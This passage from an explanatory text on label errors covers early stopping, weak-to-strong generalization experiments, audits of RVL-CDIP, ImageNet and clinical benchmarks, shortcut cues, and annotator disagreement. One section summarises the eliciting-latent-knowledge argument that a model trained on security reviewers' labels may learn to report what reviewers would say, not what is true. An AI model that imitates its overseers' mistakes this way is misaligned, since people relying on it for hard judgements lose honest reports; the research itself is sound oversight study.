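If a network learns patterns first and wrong labels later, stopping training in between should give a better model. This method, called early stopping, doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. In the cat example, the best time to stop would be when the model outputs about 80% for every cat and has not yet used the details of individual photographs.

That moment is hard to find. If the errors are random, held-back data with the same kind of errors can be enough, because a more accurate model still agrees with more of the recorded labels. Other stopping rules use only the model's predictions on the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes tested one based on how the predicted probabilities are spread over the classes. It did about as well as established rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% or more. It also did worse when each wrong label was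 the next class, so that a mislabelled 7 always became an 8.

Early stopping can also preserve a shortcut. If a model has learned that grass means cow, a correctly labelled cow on a beach is an exception to that rule, just as a mislabelled cat is an exception to the rule for cats. The model fits both exceptions late in training, so stopping early prevents it from learning either.

### The truth and the labeller's opinion

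A network has to memorise random errors one by one because they follow no rule, but a labeller's errors often follow one that a capable model could learn. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world.

Suppose security reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe, and a model trains on their labels. It could learn to predict whether a program is safe, or whether the reviewers would call it safe. These two rules give the same label unless the reviewers make a mistake, such as overlooking a flaw, in which case the recorded label fits only the second rule. Removing the mistakes from the training set would leave labels that fit both rules equally well. The rules would still give different answers on programs too complicated for the reviewers to judge,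 and those may be the programs for which people most need the model.

This argument shows that training *may* produce a model that imitates its labellers, which the Center called a human simulator. Which rule a model learns depends on what it can already compute and which rule is easier to learn. A large language model might already represent whether code is safe, and then the labels would only have to teach it to use that representation. But a model trained on human writing may also be very good at predicting what people would say.

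### Strong models with weak labellers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question at OpenAI by using a small language model as the labeller:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show what it could achieve.

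Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − labeller) / (larger model with correct labels − labeller).

The fraction of the accuracy gap recovered is 0 if a student model trained on a labeller's imperfect labels is only as accurate as the labeller, and 1 if it is as accurate as the same model trained on correct labels. In one image experiment, the labeller scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the same model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points, or 42%.

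The language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their labellers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak labellers; often over 50% for the largest students |
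| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labellers; sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The third task matters most for training chatbots, because developers use such predictions to decide which answers to reward.

Students also learned some of their labellers' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the labeller was often higher than the labeller's accuracy, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. When the labeller was much weaker than the student, accuracy often peaked and fell before the student had seen every training example once, so the student was learning a pattern in the errors and not just memorising individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the true peak, which can be found only with correct labels,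 improved recovery by 15 percentage points over training to the end and by 10 points over choosing the stopping point with the weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues took advantage of this by adding a term to the loss that favours confident predictions by the student, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term didn't help in every case, and it made smaller students slightly worse.

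### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of labelling error matters as well as the number by comparing labellers with equal accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The labeller used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the labeller's mistakes. It ended up hardly more accurate than the labeller. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The theorem about inherited errors predicts this difference, because a student filters out only the errors that its features cannot represent.

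Fine-tuning language models produced the same pattern. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the student models quickly learned those errors. When the errors were random, the student models often kept improving throughout training.

In another test, the experimenters added a sentence with the weak model's answer to every question. Recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% even with the confidence term. The students were as capable and the labels as accurate as before, but the students could now copy the labeller just by reading the added sentence, and in most cases they did little more than that.

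### Shortcuts in the labeller and choosing which labels to trust

A weak labeller may have learned a shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a linear model in which the labeller learns from one set of data and then labels another for the student. The share of minority examples, such as cows on beaches, can differ between the two sets. If the shares are equal and there are enough labels, the student always beats the labeller. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the labeller even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

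A developer who tries to remove a shortcut by giving the student more minority examples can therefore eliminate the student's advantage over the labeller. This can happen if the labeller learned from data with 5% minority examples and the student's data has 50%, because the labeller's mistakes on minority examples then make up more of what the student learns from. Liu and colleagues found supporting results on standard image datasets with shortcuts. They also improved students by retraining them only on the examples where the students were most confident, which does not require knowing which examples belong to the minority.

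*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a way to select labels before the student trains. A small network uses the labeller's internal activity to estimate whether each answer is correct, and the student trains only on the most trusted answers. The network learns this from a separate dataset with correct labels. When a labeller with an average accuracy of 53% answered general-knowledge questions, 98% of the selected answers were correct.

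The benefit varied with the models. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% on such questions before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels, 80.9% with trusted labels and 81.2% with correct ones. In another model family, a student improved from 79.4% to 86.0% with randomly selected weak labels, so filtering could add little. With filtering, the student scored 87.1%.

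Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter student recovered 96% of the possible improvement. They measure improvement from the untrained student's score, while the older measure, used by Burns and colleagues, starts from the labeller's score, which was 43.1% here. By the older measure, the student would have recovered 81% of the gap without any training. Much of what looks like learning from a weak labeller can therefore be knowledge the student already had.

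These students did well even though selecting correct labels cannot rule out that a student learns to imitate the labeller. At least in such tasks, students seem to learn the truth when imitation would fit the labels equally well. But the method needs correct labels for a similar task, and it works less well when the form of the task changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

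Another approach is to improve the labeller. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's performance that depend on the labeller's accuracy and on how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues identify two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about what happens when people label work they cannot judge reliably. The first is that their students had never trained specifically to predict the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The test with the added sentence is an extreme case, but it shows how much this difference could matter.

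The second is that the students' pretraining data contained human writing about many of the same tasks, so the labels may only have had to bring out answers the students had already seen in some form. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly avoids this problem because the student's pretraining used no class labels, and the student still recovered 42% of the gap. However, people can classify those images easily.

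Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test: having young schoolchildren label examples for a strong model. The children's mistakes would be human ones, and adults could still check the answers. Nobody could calculate the share of the gap recovered for work that no person can check, because calculating both the student's score and the score with correct labels requires knowing the right answers.

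## Audits of datasets for label errors and unintended cues

Researchers planted the cues and wrong labels in the experiments described so far, but ordinary datasets also contain both by accident. An audit is an attempt to find and count them.

One recent audit covers every page of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for comparing document classification models, and the best published accuracy on it is 98.8%. The pages come from the files of American tobacco companies and became public through lawsuits. The researchers who built the benchmark took the labels from the archive of these files and never published definitions of the categories.

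### Checking 400,000 labels

Checking a label requires knowing what its category means, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, first wrote a definition of each category based on 1,000 of its pages. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page against the definition of its recorded category. The project lead rechecked every label they rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they accepted.

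The reviewers judged 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. No category fits 5.2% of the pages, another 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many errors go in one direction. The reviewers moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo" but only 92 from "memo" to "letter".

Another team would draw some of these boundaries differently, especially the one between letters and memos. The reviewers also settled some definitions by choosing the more common label. Scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice", and the reviewers assigned them to "budget" because more of them were there. Part of the 10.5% therefore reflects inconsistent labelling rather than plain mistakes.

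Models can readily learn labelling errors that recur in the training data. About 500 pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and the archive labels three quarters of them "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 of these pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that had other labels.

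### Near-copies in the test set

A test on held-back data is supposed to use new examples. To find out how many test pages were new, Larson and Leach used an image encoder to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then compared the image details and the words on the pages. They counted a pair as near-copies if both were scans of the same page, or the same form or circular letter filled in differently.

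By this measure, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set. The share is 82% for product specifications and 2% for file folders. On pairs the researchers had judged by hand, the method made no false matches and missed about one true match in six, so the real share is probably higher. The validation set, a second set of held-back pages, has almost the same rate, so the copies are spread throughout the collection and dividing it again at random would not remove the overlap.

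Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on test pages without a near-copy. Those pages might be harder to classify, so the researchers also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP and were given only the names of the categories to choose from. Most of these models did about as well on the pages without near-copies, but one language model was 2.6 points less accurate, so some of the pages may be harder to classify from text. The pages without near-copies also have more label errors. With corrected labels, retrained models were 0.9 to 3.1 points less accurate on them.

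A shared form is a useful cue when a company sorts its own archive, just as grass is when a model only processes pictures of pastures. But accuracy that depends on such forms is a poor predictor of how well the model would do on another company's documents.

### Codes stamped on the pages

During the lawsuits, the companies stamped an identification code on nearly every page. Larson and Leach found codes on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. The codes predict a page's category, even though they have nothing to do with what makes it a letter or an invoice. Almost every code on a handwritten page begins with 5, compared with a fifth of all codes. This may be because the companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together.

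To measure how well the codes predict a page's category, the researchers trained a classifier without the rest of the page as input. It used each code's position, size and characters, and the categories of training pages with nearby numbers. It was 69% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing.

To test whether models trained on whole pages use the codes, Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages and ran trained models again. Donut, a leading model that its developers had released pre-trained, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, by far the largest loss. The models that Larson and Leach trained themselves lost between 0.1 and 4.8 points, and another published model lost 0.9. The white patches left by erasing are unlikely to be the cause, because most models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did slightly better without the codes.

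Erasing a cue from the test pages shows how much an existing model relies on it, but testing whether a model needs the cue requires retraining without it. Models trained and tested without codes scored at most one point lower than the originals, so other features were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy.

The image models relied on the codes most where the labels were bad. Erasing the codes lowered the models' scores by 12 to 18 points on test pages that fitted no category, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure, and by 2 to 4 points on the other pages. The code showed roughly where the page had been in the archive, and labelling practices varied from one part of the archive to another, so the models could learn a rule that predicted many of the wrong labels instead of memorising them. Models trained on corrected labels lost at most 1.5 points when the codes were erased.

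### What changed after repair

Larson and Leach then corrected the labels. In the test set, they gave 1,166 pages a new category and removed 3,553 that had no single clear one. LayoutLMv3, a network that uses both the words and the image of a page, had given 76% of the 1,166 pages their original, wrong label and 16% the corrected one. A simple classifier based on word counts had given 57% the wrong label and 35% the corrected one. LayoutLMv3 and Donut had been the two most accurate models under the old labels, but they were the only two whose scores fell under the new ones, because part of their lead had come from reproducing errors.

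Retraining on corrected labels raised scores by 2.2 to 2.8 points on the same corrected test pages. After all the repairs (correcting labels and removing codes and near-copies), the 13 retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than they had originally. This second increase is partly due to removing pages that no model could have classified correctly.

The researchers also collected 1,002 recent documents from public records and the web, covering 12 of the 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on both kinds of test for four of the models.

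| Model | Original test set | Codes erased from test pages only | Retrained, all repairs | Outside documents, original training labels | Outside documents, corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 (both) | 94.8% | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| Donut (image, as published) | 95.2% | 84.2% | – | 78.9% | – |

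The seven image models that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels were 22 to 28 points less accurate on the outside documents than on the original test set. Models that read text lost less accuracy. Correcting the training labels raised the image models' accuracy on the outside documents by 10 to 16 points, several times their gain on the benchmark's own test. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's improvement came from handwritten pages. It classified fewer than a third of these correctly when trained on the old labels and 93% when trained on the new ones.

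Removing the codes from the training pages, however, didn't improve most models' accuracy on outside documents. The codes were the most obvious shortcut in the collection, but they were not the main reason the models did badly elsewhere. The advantage of corrected labels may be somewhat overstated, because the same researchers labelled the outside documents using the same definitions.

### Confident learning

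Few groups can spend two years reading a dataset, so many use a trained model to find suspicious labels. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021.

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and have it give class probabilities for examples it did not train on. To cover a whole dataset, divide it into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
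2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples recorded as belonging to it.
3. Treat an example as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Count how often each recorded class goes with each likely class, and scale the counts to match the size of each class. The mismatches give an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
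5. Flag the examples that disagree most clearly with their recorded labels.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of letters and memos, with one label in ten flipped at random. A good model gives a memo a 0.9 probability of "memo" and a letter a 0.1 probability. Nine tenths of the pages labelled as memos are memos, so the threshold for "memo" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The method flags a memo labelled as a letter because its probability of 0.9 exceeds this threshold. A correctly labelled letter, at 0.1, is far below it. In this idealised case, the method finds every error and flags no correct labels.

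Suppose the dataset also includes a few office notes on headed paper. They are memos by the definitions, but 80% of them are labelled "letter". As with the calves labelled "deer", the model learns the mistake, and it gives these notes only a 0.2 probability of "memo". That is far below 0.82, so the method flags none of the wrong labels.

Larson and Leach compared confident learning with their own review of the test set, which found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or uncertain. Confident learning's estimates of the share of wrong labels ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels, and about half of its flags were correct. The method found the fewest bad labels when used with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model they tested. Among letters, almost a third of the labels were bad, and the method found about an eighth of those bad labels.

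Confident learning does better on scattered mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied it to ten widely used test sets and had people check the flagged items. They estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs most researchers use to test ImageNet models. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked most of the items the method had not flagged.

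### Relabelling ImageNet

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review of the same 50,000 photographs, and it found twice as many errors. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight and gave each object every label that applied. They worked on groups of similar classes and revised the class definitions as they went. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

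An image that shows objects from several classes can have a correct label that leaves out other correct answers. If a photograph of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard is labelled "computer mouse", a model that answers "computer keyboard" gets no credit. The label often came from the search term used to find the picture, which may not name the most prominent object.

Under the new labels, the scores of models trained on ImageNet rose by at most 1.2 points, while those of general-purpose models that handle both pictures and text rose by five or six. The difference is clearest where the review overturned a label. Among images showing a single class, EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet, was right 97% of the time when the old label was correct and 36% when it was wrong. For GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, the figures were 81% and 46%. The ImageNet model was much better overall but worse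 where the old labels were wrong, as you would expect if it had learned some of the labellers' habits. Volkov and colleagues could not trace those habits to particular training labels because they did not review the training images.

The new labels have errors too. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from those of trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time. The team has since been rechecking its work with suggestions from newer models.

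### Benchmarks built from failures

When models score too high on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the ImageNet relabelling to measure how many of the images that models still get wrong are mislabelled.

All 66 image classifiers in the main analysis missed the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Annotators could decide the labels of 1,833 of these, and found that 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all decided images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

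The reason is that correctly labelled images drop out faster. If a share π of all labels is wrong, a share *c* of the mislabelled images remains after selection and a share *f* of all images remains, then the share of wrong labels among the remaining images is π*c*/*f*. Guo's percentages correspond to roughly these counts for every 10,000 images:

| Images kept | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
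| All | 1,110 | 8,890 |
| Those that one ResNet-50 misses | 700 | 1,800 |
| Those that all 66 classifiers miss | 230 | 150 |

Going from one classifier to 66 removes more than nine tenths of the remaining correctly labelled images, because at least one classifier usually gets them right. It removes only about two thirds of the remaining mislabelled images, because a classifier can match a wrong label only by making the same mistake. Guo found that each time the number of remaining images halved, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

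The ImageNet-Hard benchmark takes half of its images from ImageNet's validation set. According to the new annotations, the benchmark accepts no correct label for 32% of these images. Correcting the accepted answers raised the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3% on images that show an ImageNet class. The model gained credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong, but lost credit for wrong answers that matched the old labels.

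ImageNet-A is an exception. One annotator checked a sample without seeing the models' answers and judged 10% of the labels to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Its builders started with images that the models had misclassified and selected clear pictures of single objects by hand. They also limited the models to 200 classes. When an image's true class is not among those 200, a model may choose the recorded label instead. That answer counts as correct, so more of the mislabelled images are excluded from the dataset.

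Checking the remaining images before release would help other benchmarks as well. Guo took images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept 444 that showed only their labelled class according to two independent relabellings. These images were still hard for other models, which got 44% of them right, compared with 22% on the unchecked set.

### Clinical and language-model benchmarks

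Some newer benchmarks take their labels from language models. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. Its builders used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and a program to calculate the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without access to the original answer. They kept an answer when at least four of the five runs agreed.

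One audit of a benchmark concluded that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Three physicians then worked out 50 cases themselves, drawn from those where the new and original labels disagreed most. Their answers matched the new labels 74% of the time and the originals 20%. Because the cases were selected for disagreement, the 20% is a poor estimate of how accurate the original labels are across the whole benchmark. The 27% figure depends mainly on another model's judgement.

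The errors affected both testing and training. Leading models appeared 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate when scored against the original labels than against the new ones. The team also trained the same model twice, once rewarding it for matching the original labels and once for matching the recalculated ones. The second version scored 13.5 points higher on cases labelled by physicians. Only the labels differed, so this shows that the errors damaged what the model learned. The difference might be smaller on less disputed cases.

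Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for label errors by comparing strong models with weak ones. If the official answer to a hard question is correct, strong models should give it more often than weak ones. If they give it less often, it is probably wrong. For each question, the researchers fitted two curves relating a model's strength to its chance of giving the official answer, one on which a strong enough model always gives it and another on which it never does. They then compared how well the curves fitted.

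The method was applied to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. GPT-5.4, after weighing the views of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious official answers to be wrong. Because the method doesn't train a model on the suspect labels, it may catch consistent errors that confident learning misses. It would still miss a wrong official answer that most strong models also give.

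Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for deciding which answer was better. The official answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors had been copied from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer. Four of the seven benchmarks record which chatbot answer is preferable, so such errors also affect the tests developers use to choose models for judging answers.

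### Cues in photographs and text

Auditors can notice a cue such as a stamped code by looking at the data, but people sometimes discover cues by examining a model. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used heat maps that mark the parts of a picture contributing most to a classifier's answer. For many pictures of horses, the map marked the corner with the photographer's tag instead of marking the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007, had such a tag.

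The researchers then edited pictures to confirm what the map suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse", and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled that picture "horse". The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so test accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

In text, the way people write examples can leave similar cues. Gururangan and colleagues examined this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it or does neither. Workers had read the first sentence and written a second one for each answer, and they fell into habits, such as often using "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction. A simple classifier given only the second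 sentence was right on about 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, and 53% of another, MultiNLI. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Models that read both sentences did much worse on the examples that this simple classifier got wrong. They could have relied on the same cues as the classifier, but selecting the examples it got wrong also picks out those with bad labels. Guo measured a related effect in a benchmark of questions about pictures. Among questions that simple shortcut rules answered wrongly, 40% had an official answer that fewer than half of the annotators had given, compared with 19% of questions overall. Bad labels may also explain some of the drop in the text experiment.

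Models trained on data with these cues don't necessarily ignore the first sentence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote first sentences so that the correct answer changed, and found that a model trained on such data could still take the new sentence into account. The 67%, like the 69% for the document codes, measures what a model could achieve with the cues and doesn't show how much a trained model relies on them.

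In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models on sentence pairs that break a pattern in MultiNLI. When every word of the second sentence in a MultiNLI pair also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. In the training data, 2,158 examples fit this pattern and 261 contradict it. The researchers wrote pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". On these pairs, four models trained on MultiNLI scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and often close to zero. Adding similar pairs to the training data greatly improved the scores, so the models could learn the distinction.

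Even a complete count of such examples would not have predicted how a particular model behaves. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On pairs that swap who did what to whom, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

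## Studies of annotators and what their labels record

The team that audited RVL-CDIP accepted that other reviewers would define some of its categories differently, so some of what an audit counts as label error may be a disagreement in judgement between two groups. To study these disagreements, researchers keep every annotator's answer, not just the final label, and examine why the answers differ.

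### How a label is made

Someone first chooses the categories and writes instructions for applying them. Several annotators then pick a category for each input, and a rule combines their answers into the label that the model trains on.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes how annotators labelled 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not sexist. The guidelines defined sexism, gave examples of eight types, and listed five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of a particular woman that has nothing to do with her gender. Three native speakers of each dialect (Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan) labelled every comment in that dialect. The researchers chose these nine people after three pilot rounds. They had first accepted anyone living in the right country, but tightened the rule after some participants' answers differed sharply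 from the rest. This change probably raised agreement before the real labelling began.

Each session contained hidden test comments with clear answers, and the annotators got 98.3% of these right on average. When a comment from an earlier session came up again, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. The recorded label was the majority's answer, but all three annotators agreed on only 65.9% of the comments.

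Labels can depend as much on the instructions as on the annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) sorted 100 texts by whether each text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. Other annotators might have improved less, because these three had written the new rules themselves.

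### Six votes out of ten

If six of ten annotators call a comment offensive, majority voting gives it the label 1, while a soft label records the share of votes, 0.6.

The loss with the majority label keeps falling as the model's probability of "offensive" approaches 1, whereas the loss with the soft label is lowest at 0.6. Similarly, the loss was lowest at 0.8 for the identical reviews, 80% of which were labelled "positive". Majority voting also gives this comment the same target as one that all ten people found offensive.

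Suppose the dataset contains many such comments, each judged by different people, and that 60% of people would call any one of them offensive. A model trained on majority labels that cannot tell these comments apart learns how often most of a comment's annotators call it offensive, which is 65% of the time with three annotators per comment, 73% with ten (if a coin toss settles ties) and 98% with a hundred. Adding annotators therefore makes soft labels a more accurate record of how divided people are, but makes majority labels less accurate.

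With a cut-off of one half, both kinds of training lead to the answer "offensive", but they would lead to different decisions on a website that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.9 and sends less certain cases to a moderator.

### Disagreement as error

On one view, each input has a single true answer and annotators differ because some of them make mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate those mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was patient records, where observers can record the same fact differently. The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators:

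1. Start with the vote shares as a first guess at the probability of each true answer.
2. Using these probabilities, estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Use the annotators' estimated error rates, and how common each answer is overall, to recalculate the probability of each true answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 70% of the time, and that the two answers are equally common. Ana calls a comment offensive, and the other two disagree. If the comment is offensive, the probability of these three votes is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.086. If it isn't, the probability is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.025. So the probability that the comment is offensive is 78%, although the majority said it wasn't. This is the same weighted vote used to combine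 the core feature and the shortcut in the worked example, with annotators in place of features.

Error rates can differ between categories, so the method can also correct for an annotator who labels too many items offensive. But it treats such strictness as a fault. In the Moroccan group, all the annotators did well on the test comments, yet one labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%. These two may simply have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

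### Disagreement as information

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the input. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that people judging whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as the number of ratings grew, so noise alone could not explain the disagreement. Barbara Plank named such disagreement "human label variation" in 2022. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) summarises Plank as arguing that disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation, not error.

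On the first view, a 6–4 vote is weak evidence that the correct label is "offensive", and more votes from reliable annotators should settle the question. On the second, a thousand careful annotators might still split 600 to 400, and the correct label would be 0.6.

### Separating interpretation from inconsistency

Both kinds of disagreement can occur in the same dataset. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine them in one formula for the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*:

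*Y*ᵢⱼₜ ~ *f*(*μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, *β*ⱼ, *ρ*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢⱼₜ)

- *μ*ⱼ is the interpretation of the item that people share.
- *δ*ᵢⱼ is how far this annotator's own settled interpretation differs from it.
- *β*ⱼ is how hard or ambiguous the item is for everyone.
- *ρ*ᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency across items, such as often missing sarcasm.
- *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is a passing slip, for instance from tiredness.

The function *f* turns these into a choice of category. If *δ* is zero for everyone, there is a single true answer and all disagreement is some kind of error. Otherwise, two people can each label an item correctly by their own standards and still disagree.

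The Arabic comments allow a rough test of how much disagreement comes from slips. Suppose all annotators had the same probability *p* of calling a given comment sexist. One person's answers on two occasions would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three people would split with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times as large. Annotators changed their answers on 6.6% of repeated comments, so the three should have split on about 10%, but they split on 34%. There were only 96 repeats, and people may have remembered some of their earlier answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the disagreement was between people with stable views. The calculation can't show whether those views were different interpretations (*δ*) or lasting bad habits (*ρ*).

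Chew and colleagues tried to separate these with a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators judged 500 sentence pairs and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When they counted only those of their own labels that annotators later rejected as mistakes, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items, so they seem to have found those answers sensible even when others disagreed.

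The researchers conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but their final test supports this less clearly. They modelled whether each annotator, acting as judge, accepted each label. If people had their own truths, acceptance should have varied much more with who wrote the label, and with the particular pairing of writer and judge, than with the item. The variances were 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairings, against 0.94 for items. The largest, 1.16, was for how strict the judges were. Four annotators are also too few to say much about how people in general differ. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) does find other individual patterns in the same data, such as differences in how often each annotator uses each label.

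### Training on the votes

If the votes contain information, a model trained on them should do better than one trained on majority labels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small and blurry enough for people to disagree about. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements from 2,571 online workers, or about 51 per image.

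They trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with the standard single labels and once with the vote shares. With the vote shares, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures of related but different things, such as zebras in place of horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The loss improved more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the unfamiliar pictures, mainly because the networks were less confident when they were wrong. Giving every image in a class the same average vote shares helped less than using each image's own, so the networks were learning something from the votes on individual images. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement, so a project could save money by collecting extra votes only for those.

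In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) returned to CIFAR-10H with a ResNet-18 and compared several ways of using the votes. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Mixup, a standard technique, blends pairs of training images and their labels without using individual votes.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss against the human votes |
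|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Vote shares (soft labels) | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.51 |
| One vote drawn at random for each pass through the data | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.51 |
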